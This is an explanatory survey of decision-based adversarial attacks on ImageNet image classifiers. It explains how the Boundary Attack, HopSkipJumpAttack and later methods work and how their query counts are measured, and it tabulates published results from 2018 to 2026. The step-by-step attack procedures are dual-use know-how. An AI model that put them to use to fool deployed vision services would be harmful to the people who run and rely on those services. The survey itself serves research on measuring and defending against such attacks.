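# How many queries decision-based attacks need on ImageNet, and why

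## What a decision-based attack is and what it can see

A decision-based attack is a way to make an image classifier give a wrong answer when the attacker sees only the label it returns. Some researchers call this a "hard-label attack". The attacker submits an image, reads the label, changes the image a little and submits it again, until the image looks almost like the original photograph but still gets a wrong label. Each submitted image, answered with one label, is a query, and queries are the main resource an attack uses. On ImageNet, the collection of photographs researchers usually use to test such attacks, published methods have needed from about a thousand to more than two million queries for a single image. The numbers vary partly because methods have improved over the years, and partly because the attacker's goal and the required smallness of the change differ.

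### What the attacker gets to see

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its top label. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, and the alteration is called a perturbation. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) define the terms in much this way in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Perturbations can be very faint. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a well-known network that may correctly label an image as a tiger cat but label it as a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that people still recognise the original object in such an image.

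The difficulty of finding the perturbation depends on how much of the classifier the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute the gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the score of a wrong class fastest. A score-based attacker sees only the scores, but can approximate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. A decision-based attacker sees only the top label. An attacker can also craft the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which is another classifier that the attacker knows fully, but such examples do not always fool the real target, particularly when the attacker wants one specific wrong label.

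The label-only setting occurs in practice. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the final decision.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They attacked one ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, under three levels of access. Each time, they tried to make it output a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range.

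| What each query returned | Images attacked | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Removing the top label's probability, the last number the attacker could see, multiplied the median query count by 54. Much of that increase comes from the method, however. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and checking how often the target label survived, so each estimate required a batch of queries. A year later, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed tens of thousands of queries, not millions, for targeted perturbations on ImageNet that people could not notice. The two groups used different criteria for success, so the figures are not exactly comparable,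 but label-only attacks are clearly more feasible than the bottom row of the table suggests.

### The problem in symbols

Write x for the original image, as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and C(x) for its top label. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to φ(x′) = 1,

where φ(x′) equals 1 if the attack has succeeded at x′ and some other fixed value if it has not. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so success means C(x′) ≠ C(x). In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t in advance, and success means C(x′) = t.

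Chen and colleagues write φ as the sign of a margin S. For an untargeted attack, S(x′) is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, it is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes. In both cases the attack succeeds where S is positive, and the decision boundary is the surface where S equals zero. A white-box attacker can differentiate S, a score-based attacker can evaluate it, and a decision-based attacker learns only whether it is positive.

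The minimum distance is the smallest possible value of ‖x′ − x‖, which is the distance from the original image to the nearest point on the boundary. An attack with a finite number of queries at best comes close to it, so experimenters usually set a limit on perturbation size and a query budget, then count the images for which the attack finds a perturbation under the limit within the budget.

### ImageNet, and how large a perturbation of size 5 is

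ImageNet became a benchmark through a yearly competition in recognising objects, which began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The collection has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, including "sea snake" and "sandwich" (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016).

A network accepts images of one fixed size. Chen and colleagues rescaled theirs to 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image consists of 224×224×3 = 150,528 numbers. Inception-v3 takes 299×299 pixels by default, or 268,203 numbers. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) kept that size for consistency with earlier work. Each number is a separate dimension in which the attacker can move. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images used in many of the same papers, has 32×32×3 = 3,072 dimensions,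 49 times fewer than the smaller ImageNet format.

There are two common ways to measure the perturbation. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change in any single value. Perturbation sizes are L2 norms unless stated otherwise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

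An L2 size means little until one spreads it over the image. Following a formula from Chen and colleagues, divide the size by the square root of the number of dimensions and multiply by 255, the top of the scale on which image files store brightness. For a size of 5 on a 224×224 image:

5 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 5 / 388 × 255 ≈ 3.3

So pixel values change by about 3 steps out of 255 on average, which is hard to see. On a 299×299 image, a perturbation of size 5 averages only about 2.5 steps because it is spread over more values. These are root-mean-square averages; the plain average of the changes can be smaller but not larger. The L2 norm also allows uneven changes. Switching 25 values from fully dark to fully bright and leaving the rest alone is also a perturbation of size 5.

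L∞ limits are on a different scale from L2 limits. The 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed is nearly 13 steps out of 255. If all 268,203 of Inception-v3's input values changed by that much, the L2 size of the change would be about 26.

### Why the attack starts from the wrong end

If a decision-based attacker started with the original photograph and added a little noise, the classifier would return the correct label. A hundred more tries with different noise would return the same label, and the attacker could not tell which had come closest to working. A score-based attacker would see the correct class's score fall by a fraction of a per cent on some tries and could follow the trend. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilt 29 query-based attacks in a common code base, found that score-based attacks start on the correctly labelled side of the decision boundary and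 try to cross it, while decision-based attacks start on the other side and move back towards the original photograph.

The attacker therefore begins with an image that already has a wrong label, even if it looks nothing like the original. For an untargeted attack, random noise is enough. Brendel and colleagues drew every pixel value at random and discarded any image that did not fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues blended noise into the original and raised its share until the label changed. At 224×224 pixels, uniform random noise lies at a distance of about 112 from a plain grey image, and the attack may have to reduce the distance from the original to 5 or less.

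For a targeted attack the starting image is any picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Without one, the target is very hard to hit. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested this for L∞ attacks, using directions in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount. They took the pattern of ups and downs either from a picture of the target class or from an unrelated picture, and followed each direction outward from the original. On ImageNet 10.1% of the first kind ever reached the target class, and 0.5% of the second. (A straight line to the target picture itself always gets there, which is why L2 attacks simply start at that picture.)

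Once across, the attacker wants to stay close to the boundary, because almost all the information is there. Take an image exactly on the boundary and move it a short distance in a random direction. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, the label is equally likely to come out right or wrong, and the answer is worth a full bit. Now start from slightly inside the misclassified region. In 150,528 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so a random step of length δ typically moves the image only about δ/388 towards the boundary or away from it. Chen and colleagues use an inequality that shows how severe this is. If the image sits at distance h from a flat boundary, the share of random steps that cross is at most

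(2/c) · exp(−c²/2), with c = √(d − 2) · h/δ.

If h is one hundredth of δ, then c is about 3.9, and fewer than 3 steps in 10,000 cross the boundary. The attacker could therefore have guessed the answers for the other steps without querying the model.

### The Boundary Attack

The simplest decision-based attack that works on ImageNet is the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues. It follows a random walk along the decision boundary that drifts towards the original image. Each step goes as follows.

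1. Draw random noise, one Gaussian number per pixel value, scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and add it to the current image. Then pull the result back onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. The image has now moved sideways and is no closer than before.
2. Move a small fraction ε of the distance straight towards the original.
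3. Query the classifier. If the label is still wrong (or still the target label), keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one and draw new noise.

The sideways step size δ and the inward step size ε control the attack, which adjusts both as it runs. The attack first queries the image produced by a sideways step. Where the boundary is flat, about half of these images should still be misclassified. If far fewer are, the steps are so long that the boundary's curvature matters, and the attack reduces δ. If half or more are, it increases δ. The attack tries an inward step, which takes a second query, only if the sideways image is still misclassified, and it adjusts ε by the success rate in the same way. Near the original image, ε has to be very small for any inward step to succeed, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

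The Boundary Attack is crude, but its final perturbations are about as small as those of attacks that use the gradient. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, by the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of dimensions. The Boundary Attack reached 1.0×10⁻⁷, between two white-box attacks with full use of the gradient, DeepFool (7.5×10⁻⁸) and Carlini–Wagner (2.2×10⁻⁷). It used only labels, and needed about 1.2 million queries per image. Ten runs on one photograph ended in essentially two different perturbations of similar size, which suggests that the walk settles into a nearby local minimum and cannot detect whether a lower one exists elsewhere.

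In step 3, the Boundary Attack uses a rejected image only to adjust its step sizes, although testing that image takes as many queries as testing an accepted one. It doesn't use the direction that led back to the correct label, even though that direction gives information about which way the boundary faces.

### The loop that most later attacks share

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, keeps those answers. It runs a three-part loop that many later attacks follow or modify.

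1. Find the boundary. The current image has a wrong label and the original has the right one, so somewhere on the line between them the label changes. A binary search locates the place: query the midpoint, keep the half in which the change must lie, and repeat. This is the boundary search.
2. Choose a direction. From the boundary point, submit a batch of randomly perturbed copies, 100 in the first round and more in later ones. Average the random perturbations, counting those that gave a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly along the boundary normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary.
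3. Move. Step in that direction, into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label is wrong. Then return to the first part.

The third part moves the image away from the boundary and often away from the original too. This helps because the next boundary search runs along a different line. If the boundary is tilted with respect to the line from the original, the new line meets it at a point closer to the original. The gain disappears when the line meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues proved that the loop converges to such a point if there are two classes, the boundary is smooth and the attacker knows the exact gradient. That point need not be the nearest one to the original. They suspected that targeted runs, which start from an arbitrary picture of the target class, sometimes get stuck at a bad one.

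Later authors have mostly worked on the second part. Some improve the estimate of the normal, and others drop it and use the geometry of the boundary to pick the next point to try. A third group, including Xu and colleagues, describes the problem in terms of directions. For every direction θ from the original image, the label first changes at some distance f(θ), and the attack adjusts θ to make f(θ) small. Finding each value of f requires a separate boundary search.

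The query count matters to people who test or defend a model because it determines whether an attack is practical. Ilyas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400 at one commercial service's price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries. Services such as Google Cloud also limit the rate of requests, and a long run of nearly identical images may expose the attacker.

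## What "queries to reach a fixed perturbation size" means

An attacker who pays per query wants to know how many queries it takes to get a perturbation below a given size. Many papers report one of three slightly different numbers: the perturbation size after a fixed number of queries, the share of images under a size limit by then, or the number of queries until an image first gets under the limit. All three can come from one experiment, but they can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

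### One table, three ways to read it

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, give exact formulas for the first two. They start from the best result so far. After k queries on an original image x, that is

d(k, x) = the smallest ‖q − x‖ among the first k queried images q with φ(q) = 1.

(With brackets after it, d is a distance; on its own it is still the number of dimensions.) This value can only fall or stay level, even when an attack deliberately steps away from the original, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. Its average over all N test images is d(k). For a size limit s and a query budget K, the success rate is

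S(s, K) = (number of images with d(K, x) ≤ s) / N.

The third quantity, the query count, follows from the same function:

T(s, x) = the smallest k with d(k, x) ≤ s.

The attacker has both images and can measure the distance between them without a query, so it can stop at exactly this point.

In this invented example, attack A works on five images with a perturbation size limit of 5 and a budget of 5,000 queries. The middle columns give the smallest size found so far.

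| Image | After 500 | After 1,000 | After 2,000 | After 5,000 | Queries to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 700 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 900 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 40 | 33 | 25 | 14 | never |
| Mean size | 14.4 | 10 | 7 | 4 | |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | |

Averaging a column gives the mean size at that budget, and the share of entries in the column that are 5 or less is the success rate. An image's query count is the number of queries at which the size in its row first drops to 5 or less. An image is within the limit after K queries exactly when its query count is K or less, so the success rate plotted against the budget is the cumulative distribution of the query counts. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes the same kind of plot,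 which researchers use to compare general-purpose optimisation programs.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO* that the number of evaluations needed to reach a target is the only available measure with a general quantitative meaning. This applies well to attacks, because doubling the number of queries doubles the attacker's work, but a perturbation of size 4 is not twice as bad for the attacker as one of size 2 if nobody can see either.

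An attack's success rate is informative only alongside a limit on perturbation size. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* that their attack has a 100% success rate because its boundary search always returns a misclassified image. That image may still look nothing like the original, so they report mean perturbation sizes at six budgets from 300 to 10,000 queries, with a dash where an attack has not yet found any misclassified image.

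### The image that never succeeds

Attack A has no query count for image 5 because it failed there. Suppose attack B reaches size 5 on all five images, after 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200 and 3,600 queries. Experimenters commonly treat A's failure in one of three ways.

| Treatment of the failure | A, mean | A, median | B, mean | B, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 800 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Capped at the budget of 5,000 | 1,640 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
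| Unfinished (more than 5,000) | at least 1,640 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

On the same runs, A looks almost twice as fast as B on average if the failure is dropped, but slower than B if the failure is counted at the query cap.

Dropping failures favors attacks that fail on difficult images. Capping them is fairer, but it makes the mean depend on the budget. With a budget of 10,000 queries, A's mean would have been 2,640 if image 5 had still failed. The third treatment records only that image 5 needs more than 5,000 queries. This gives only a lower bound on the mean, but the median is still 900 because it depends only on the middle image. If more than half the images fail, the median is also unknown, and we can report only that it exceeds the budget. *COCO* (2016), the platform paper from the same benchmarking project, also accepts a missing count as a possible outcome.

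The median can also be misleading because it may not change when an attack fails on some images. B's median would be 1,000 whether its slowest image took 3,600 queries or failed outright, so a median query count needs to be reported with the success rate.

Papers often leave failed attacks out of their query counts. Zheng and colleagues compute both the average and the median over successful attacks only, with a budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They explain that most targeted attacks would have failed on every image with only 10,000. To compare how hard different classifiers are to attack, they divide the average count by the success rate. This penalises failures, but by less than the number of queries the failures used. In the example, A would score 800 / 0.8 = 1,000, although it used 8,200 queries for four successes, or 2,050 each.

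Averaging queries over successful images alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares eight attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier. With a budget of 5,000 queries per image, HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 884 queries and succeeded on 10% of the images, while SurFree (Maho et al.) averaged 1,410 and succeeded on 52%. These averages must cover only successes, because HopSkipJumpAttack used its whole budget on 90% of the images. If each failure is counted as 5,000 queries, the averages become about 4,590 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 3,130 for SurFree. The medians over successes are even more misleading, at 141 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 1,062 for SurFree.

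An average over successes also rises with the query budget, because a larger budget allows the attack to succeed on harder images, which then count toward the average. SurFree's average in the same comparison was 43 queries at a budget of 100. The paper also notes that succeeding on hard images where a rival fails raises its own attack's average query count.

### Where the average curve crosses the limit

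Many papers plot mean perturbation size against queries, but the point where the curve crosses 5 can be far from the average query count. In the example, the mean size is 7 after 2,000 queries and 4 after 5,000. If it falls in a straight line between them, it crosses 5 at 4,000 queries. But four of the five images reached the limit within 1,100 queries, and no treatment of the failure gave a mean or median near 4,000 at this budget. The crossing comes so late because image 5's large perturbation kept the mean above 5. The curve can also make the attack look more successful than it was. After 5,000 queries the mean size is under the limit, but image 5 is still at 14 and has no query count.

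Real results are skewed in the same way. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, SurFree's mean perturbation size was 10.2, just above a limit of 10, but Maho and colleagues found that 57% of images were at 10 or below. The attack with the smaller mean size can even have the lower success rate. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, with their own PARS-OPT and the earlier Prior-OPT, both using the same two surrogate models. After 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had the smaller mean size (12.25 against 12.66) but a slightly lower success rate (65.1% against 65.6%). The success rates differ by only about five images in a thousand, which is a tie in practice.

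A curve of median sizes doesn't have this problem. The median size drops to 5 when half the images have reached 5, and the number of queries used by then is the median query count, with failures treated as unfinished. In the example, that number is 900. So a reader can take a median query count from a plot or table of median sizes, at least to within the spacing of the budgets, but can't get a mean query count from mean sizes in the same way.

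### Queries and iterations

Some papers plot iterations of the attack on the horizontal axis when they should plot queries. One iteration of HopSkipJumpAttack is one pass through its three-part loop. The number of queries used to estimate the boundary normal grows with the square root of the iteration number, from 100 in the first iteration to 500 in the twenty-fifth. The first five iterations use about 840 queries for these estimates and iterations 21 to 25 use about 2,400, but both groups take up the same width on an iteration axis.

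The attack makes almost no progress while it builds an estimate, because it is only testing small changes around one boundary point. A plot of perturbation size against queries therefore shows a plateau during each estimate, followed by a drop. Plotting against iterations hides the plateaus, and Maho and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had done this. When they plotted against queries, the plateaus were visible even in an average over 350 images, because the attack makes its estimates at the same query counts for every image. Starting with batches of 100 gave longer plateaus than starting with batches of 10.

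Most images first get under a perturbation limit at the end of a plateau, so a slightly stricter limit can add several hundred queries to an image's count or none. If the query budget runs out in the middle of a plateau, the count includes queries that have not yet reduced the perturbation.

### The usual size limits

There is no standard limit. Maho and colleagues used L2 limits of 30, 10 and 5, and *$L_p$-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) used 20, 10 and 5. Zheng and colleagues used 3. Xu and colleagues let the limit grow with image size, as √(0.001·d), so that the allowed mean squared change per pixel value is the same at every size. Their limit is 12.3 at 224×224 pixels and 16.4 at 299×299. The next table converts each limit to a root-mean-square change per pixel value, in steps out of 255.

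| L2 limit | 224×224 pixels | 299×299 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| √(0.001·d) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 19.7 | 14.8 |

The choice of perturbation limit can change which attack looks better. Maho and colleagues found that, with 500 queries, GeoDA, an attack from 2020, succeeded on more images than its contemporary QEBA at a limit of 30 (79% against 71%) but on fewer at a limit of 10 (25% against 32%). A stricter limit also raises the number of queries needed, often steeply.

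For L∞ attacks, common limits are 0.03, which Zheng and colleagues used, 8/255 (about 0.031), 0.05 and 16/255 (about 0.063). An L∞ limit also caps the L2 size at √d times that limit. If every value in a 224×224 image changes by 8/255, the L2 size is 12.2, nearly equal to the L2 limit of √(0.001·d). The two limits are still not interchangeable, because the L2 limit lets some values change by more than 8/255 if others change by less.

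The Boundary Attack scores of Brendel and colleagues, which are median squared distances divided by d, need one more conversion. The perturbation size is

√(score × d).

Taking a square root keeps the images in the same order, so it converts a median correctly, but not a mean. They describe pixel values from 0 to 255, but their scores only make sense on a scale of 0 to 1. Their score of 3.6×10⁻³ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, converts to a size of 1.7. This is close to the 1.5 that Chen and colleagues, who scaled pixels to 0–1, measured for the same attack on the same digits after 20,000 queries.

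On ResNet-50, the ImageNet score of 1.0×10⁻⁷ corresponds to a perturbation size of √(10⁻⁷ × 150,528) ≈ 0.12. A size of 5 would have been a score of 1.7×10⁻⁴. The 1.2 million queries that Brendel and colleagues reported for this network produced a perturbation about 40 times smaller than a limit of 5 requires, and they noted that far fewer queries are enough for a change people can barely see. In Chen and colleagues' results for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, the median size was 32 after 5,000 queries and 2.7 after 20,000, so the median fell below 5 somewhere between those two query counts.

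## Query counts reported on ImageNet from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 a decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to get an ImageNet photograph misclassified with a perturbation of size 5. By 2019 a few thousand were enough, and under a common L∞ limit the best attack of 2026 needs about 40 for a typical image. Getting one particular wrong label still takes many more queries. Counts given as "about" are estimates, interpolated linearly between the two nearest query budgets in a paper's results.

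### The first attacks, 2018 and 2019

The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to reach a far smaller perturbation than most attackers need. Cheng, Le and colleagues (*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, 2018) stopped it earlier and compared it with their own Opt-attack, which adjusts the direction from the original image instead of moving along the boundary. They ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 photographs and recorded the mean L2 size of the perturbations.

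| Attack | Mean queries | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| Opt-attack | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| Opt-attack | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| Opt-attack | 237,342 | 3.11 |

The mean perturbation size falls below 5 after about 184,000 queries for the Boundary Attack and about 120,000 for Opt-attack, a saving of about a third on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Opt-attack needs three to four times fewer queries, but that ratio comes from tests on handwritten digits.

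HopSkipJumpAttack brought the big drop in query counts a year later. Chen and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 with 100 photographs from ten classes, but recorded medians and tested both untargeted and targeted attacks.

| Attack and goal | Median size after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt-attack, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
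| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt-attack, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Untargeted, HopSkipJumpAttack's median passes 5 at about 3,500 queries, and probably a little earlier, because these curves fall steeply at first and then flatten. The two older attacks need many times more. (How many is hard to say: the Boundary Attack gets below 5 within 20,000 queries here, against about 184,000 in the earlier test on the same kind of network.)

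Targeted attacks need many more queries. HopSkipJumpAttack's targeted perturbations were still larger after 20,000 queries than its untargeted ones were after 1,000. The same is true of the L∞ version. Its median untargeted perturbation was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so it falls below 0.05 at about 1,700. Its median targeted perturbation was still 0.091 after 20,000.

### Eleven attacks on the same thousand photographs

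The next attacks included QEBA and GeoDA in 2020, SurFree and the Tangent Attack in 2021, and CGBA in 2023. Their main results are hard to compare because each paper chose its own classifier, images and measure of success. *QEBA*, for example, ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of photographs and measured success by mean squared error.

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to the search for a direction. They used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and two classifiers: Inception-v4, a convolutional network that takes 299×299 images, and Swin Transformer, which takes 224×224 images. They recorded the mean L2 size of the perturbation at budgets of 2,000 to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 2,000 to 20,000 for targeted ones. Their size limit was 16.4 for Inception-v4 and 12.3 for Swin.

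The next table gives their untargeted results on Inception-v4 for every attack that works without a surrogate model. The last column gives the estimated number of queries at which the mean perturbation size falls below 16.4. Sign-OPT is a successor to Opt-attack that needs fewer queries, AHA uses the answers to its earlier queries to guide new ones, and the Evolutionary Attack mutates a perturbation and keeps the improvements. QEBA, CGBA-H (a variant of CGBA), AHA and ARS-OPT-S restrict their random perturbations to a search subspace.

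| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | Passes 16.4 at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 38.48 | 26.35 | 20.17 | 16.37 | 13.82 | 8,000 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 26.31 | 17.92 | 14.19 | 11.65 | 6,800 |
| Tangent Attack | 42.23 | 25.86 | 17.80 | 14.17 | 11.69 | 6,800 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 42.66 | 25.32 | 17.60 | 13.38 | 10.84 | 6,600 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 15.74 | 11.68 | 9.30 | 5,800 |
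| AHA | 42.06 | 23.52 | 15.41 | 11.10 | 8.52 | 5,800 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 23.27 | 14.97 | 11.07 | 8.79 | 5,700 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 14.33 | 12.49 | 11.01 | 9.69 | 3,300 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 10.38 | 6.46 | 4.85 | 3.92 | 3,200 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 8.08 | 5.82 | 4.26 | 3.66 | 2,000 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 7.83 | 5.86 | 4.61 | 4.10 | under 2,000 |

Seven of the eleven attacks pass the limit after 5,700 to 8,000 queries, and the best two need about 2,000 or fewer. Momentum alone did not help ARS-OPT here, since ARS-OPT needs slightly more queries than Sign-OPT to pass the limit.

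The ranking also depends on the stopping point. GeoDA's perturbation is much smaller than Sign-OPT's after 2,000 queries but larger after 10,000, because GeoDA's progress slows sharply once the perturbation is moderately small. At the stricter perturbation limit of 5, QEBA needs about 7,100 queries, CGBA-H about 7,400 and ARS-OPT-S about 7,800. None of the other eight attacks reaches that limit within 10,000 queries.

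Some of the figures in this table predate it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures, apart from rounding, for HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT, GeoDA and SurFree on Inception-v4. The two papers share several authors, and the matching numbers come from a single measurement, so they are not independent confirmation.

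The estimates in the last column are also too high for a typical image because they come from means. In Xu and colleagues' test on CLIP, PARS-OPT with two surrogate models brought the mean down to the limit at 4,000 queries, but half the images had reached it after about 2,200. If the other attacks have similarly skewed results, the median counts on Inception-v4 could be much lower than the table's estimates.

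### The same attacks on other classifiers

Here are the corresponding estimates for targeted attacks on Inception-v4 and for both goals on Swin. GeoDA has no targeted results.

| Attack | Inception-v4, targeted, to 16.4 | Swin, untargeted, to 12.3 | Swin, targeted, to 12.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | over 20,000 | over 10,000 | over 20,000 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | over 20,000 | 8,900 | over 20,000 |
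| Tangent Attack | over 20,000 | 8,800 | over 20,000 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 19,100 | over 10,000 | over 20,000 |
| ARS-OPT | 15,300 | 6,300 | 10,900 |
| AHA | 10,100 | over 10,000 | over 20,000 |
| Sign-OPT | 19,900 | 8,100 | over 20,000 |
| GeoDA | – | over 10,000 | – |
| ARS-OPT-S | 9,500 | 3,700 | 7,200 |
| QEBA | 11,400 | 5,900 | 14,300 |
| CGBA-H | 13,200 | 6,200 | 16,800 |

Swin is harder to attack than Inception-v4 for almost every method, although its images have fewer dimensions. The limits on perturbation size allow the same average change per pixel value for both classifiers, so a stricter limit doesn't explain the difference. GeoDA is affected most. Its mean perturbation size falls below the limit after about 3,300 queries on Inception-v4, but is still 19.1 after 10,000 queries on Swin. ARS-OPT is affected least, and its use of momentum seems to help on Swin. It needs about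 6,300 queries for untargeted attacks, compared with 8,100 for Sign-OPT, and the gap is wider for targeted attacks.

Ma and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on several networks that all take 224×224 images, so image size doesn't explain the differences in query counts between them. The attack's mean perturbation size falls below 12.3 after about 4,200 queries on ResNet-101, 4,300 on ViT (the original vision transformer), 6,300 on a later transformer called GC ViT and 8,100 on Swin. Changing the classifier can therefore nearly double the count when the attack, the goal and the size limit are fixed. Being a transformer evidently doesn't explain Swin's higher count, because ViT is also a transformer and needs about as many queries as ResNet-101.

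CLIP was even harder to attack. Xu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on its ViT-L/14 version with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% and ARS-OPT on 30.7%, so the median count for both is above 10,000. PARS-OPT with two surrogate models reached 78.8%. They didn't try QEBA or CGBA-H, the strongest of the older attacks on Inception-v4, against CLIP, so these figures don't show how well CLIP resists label-only attacks in general.

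### Why a chosen label takes more queries

On Inception-v4, targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, need about 3.5 times as many queries as untargeted ones for Sign-OPT, 3 times as many for ARS-OPT-S, nearly 6 times as many for QEBA and less than twice as many for AHA. In Chen and colleagues' results for HopSkipJumpAttack, the factor is above 20, judging by the untargeted median at 1,000 queries and the targeted median at 20,000.

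Part of the gap follows from the definitions. Write D(t) for the distance from the original image to the nearest image with the label t. The minimum distance for an untargeted attack is then

D = the smallest D(t) over all wrong labels t.

On ImageNet, D is the smallest of 999 distances D(t), one for each incorrect label t. A targeted attack has to reach one particular label, so its distance is at least D and usually larger.

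This explanation is incomplete, because targeted attacks are still far from their minimum distance at the usual query limits. Chen and colleagues cite a targeted L2 distance of 0.96 on ImageNet for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, while HopSkipJumpAttack reached 10.95 with 20,000 queries. Xu and colleagues' results on Swin show a similar gap between two attacks that use labels alone. After 20,000 targeted queries on the same photographs, from the same starting images, the mean perturbation size was 12.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 3.79 for ARS-OPT-S. Most of those photographs therefore had small targeted perturbations that HopSkipJumpAttack had not found.

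The number of classes seems to matter a great deal for the search. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. After 5,000 queries on a ResNet, the targeted median was 2 times the untargeted one on CIFAR-10 (0.41 against 0.21) and more than 11 times on CIFAR-100 (0.92 against 0.08). Dimension can't explain this difference, because the images in both datasets are the same size. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, the targeted median was 17 times the untargeted one.

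Yuan and colleagues also found that directions taken from an unrelated picture reached the target class 21.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 0.5% on ImageNet. With more classes, each class occupies less of the space around a photograph, and an attack that leaves the target class does not count as successful if it lands in another wrong class.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet also tend to start further from the original image. The Boundary Attack hardly moves in its first few thousand queries, so its median distances after 1,000 queries roughly show where the runs in Chen and colleagues' experiment began. Untargeted attacks, which start from noise, began at a distance of about 37, and targeted attacks, which start from another photograph, began at about 87. Within 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack cut the untargeted distance by roughly three quarters and the targeted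 distance by less than a fifth. This slower progress hinders targeted attacks more than the longer starting distance does.

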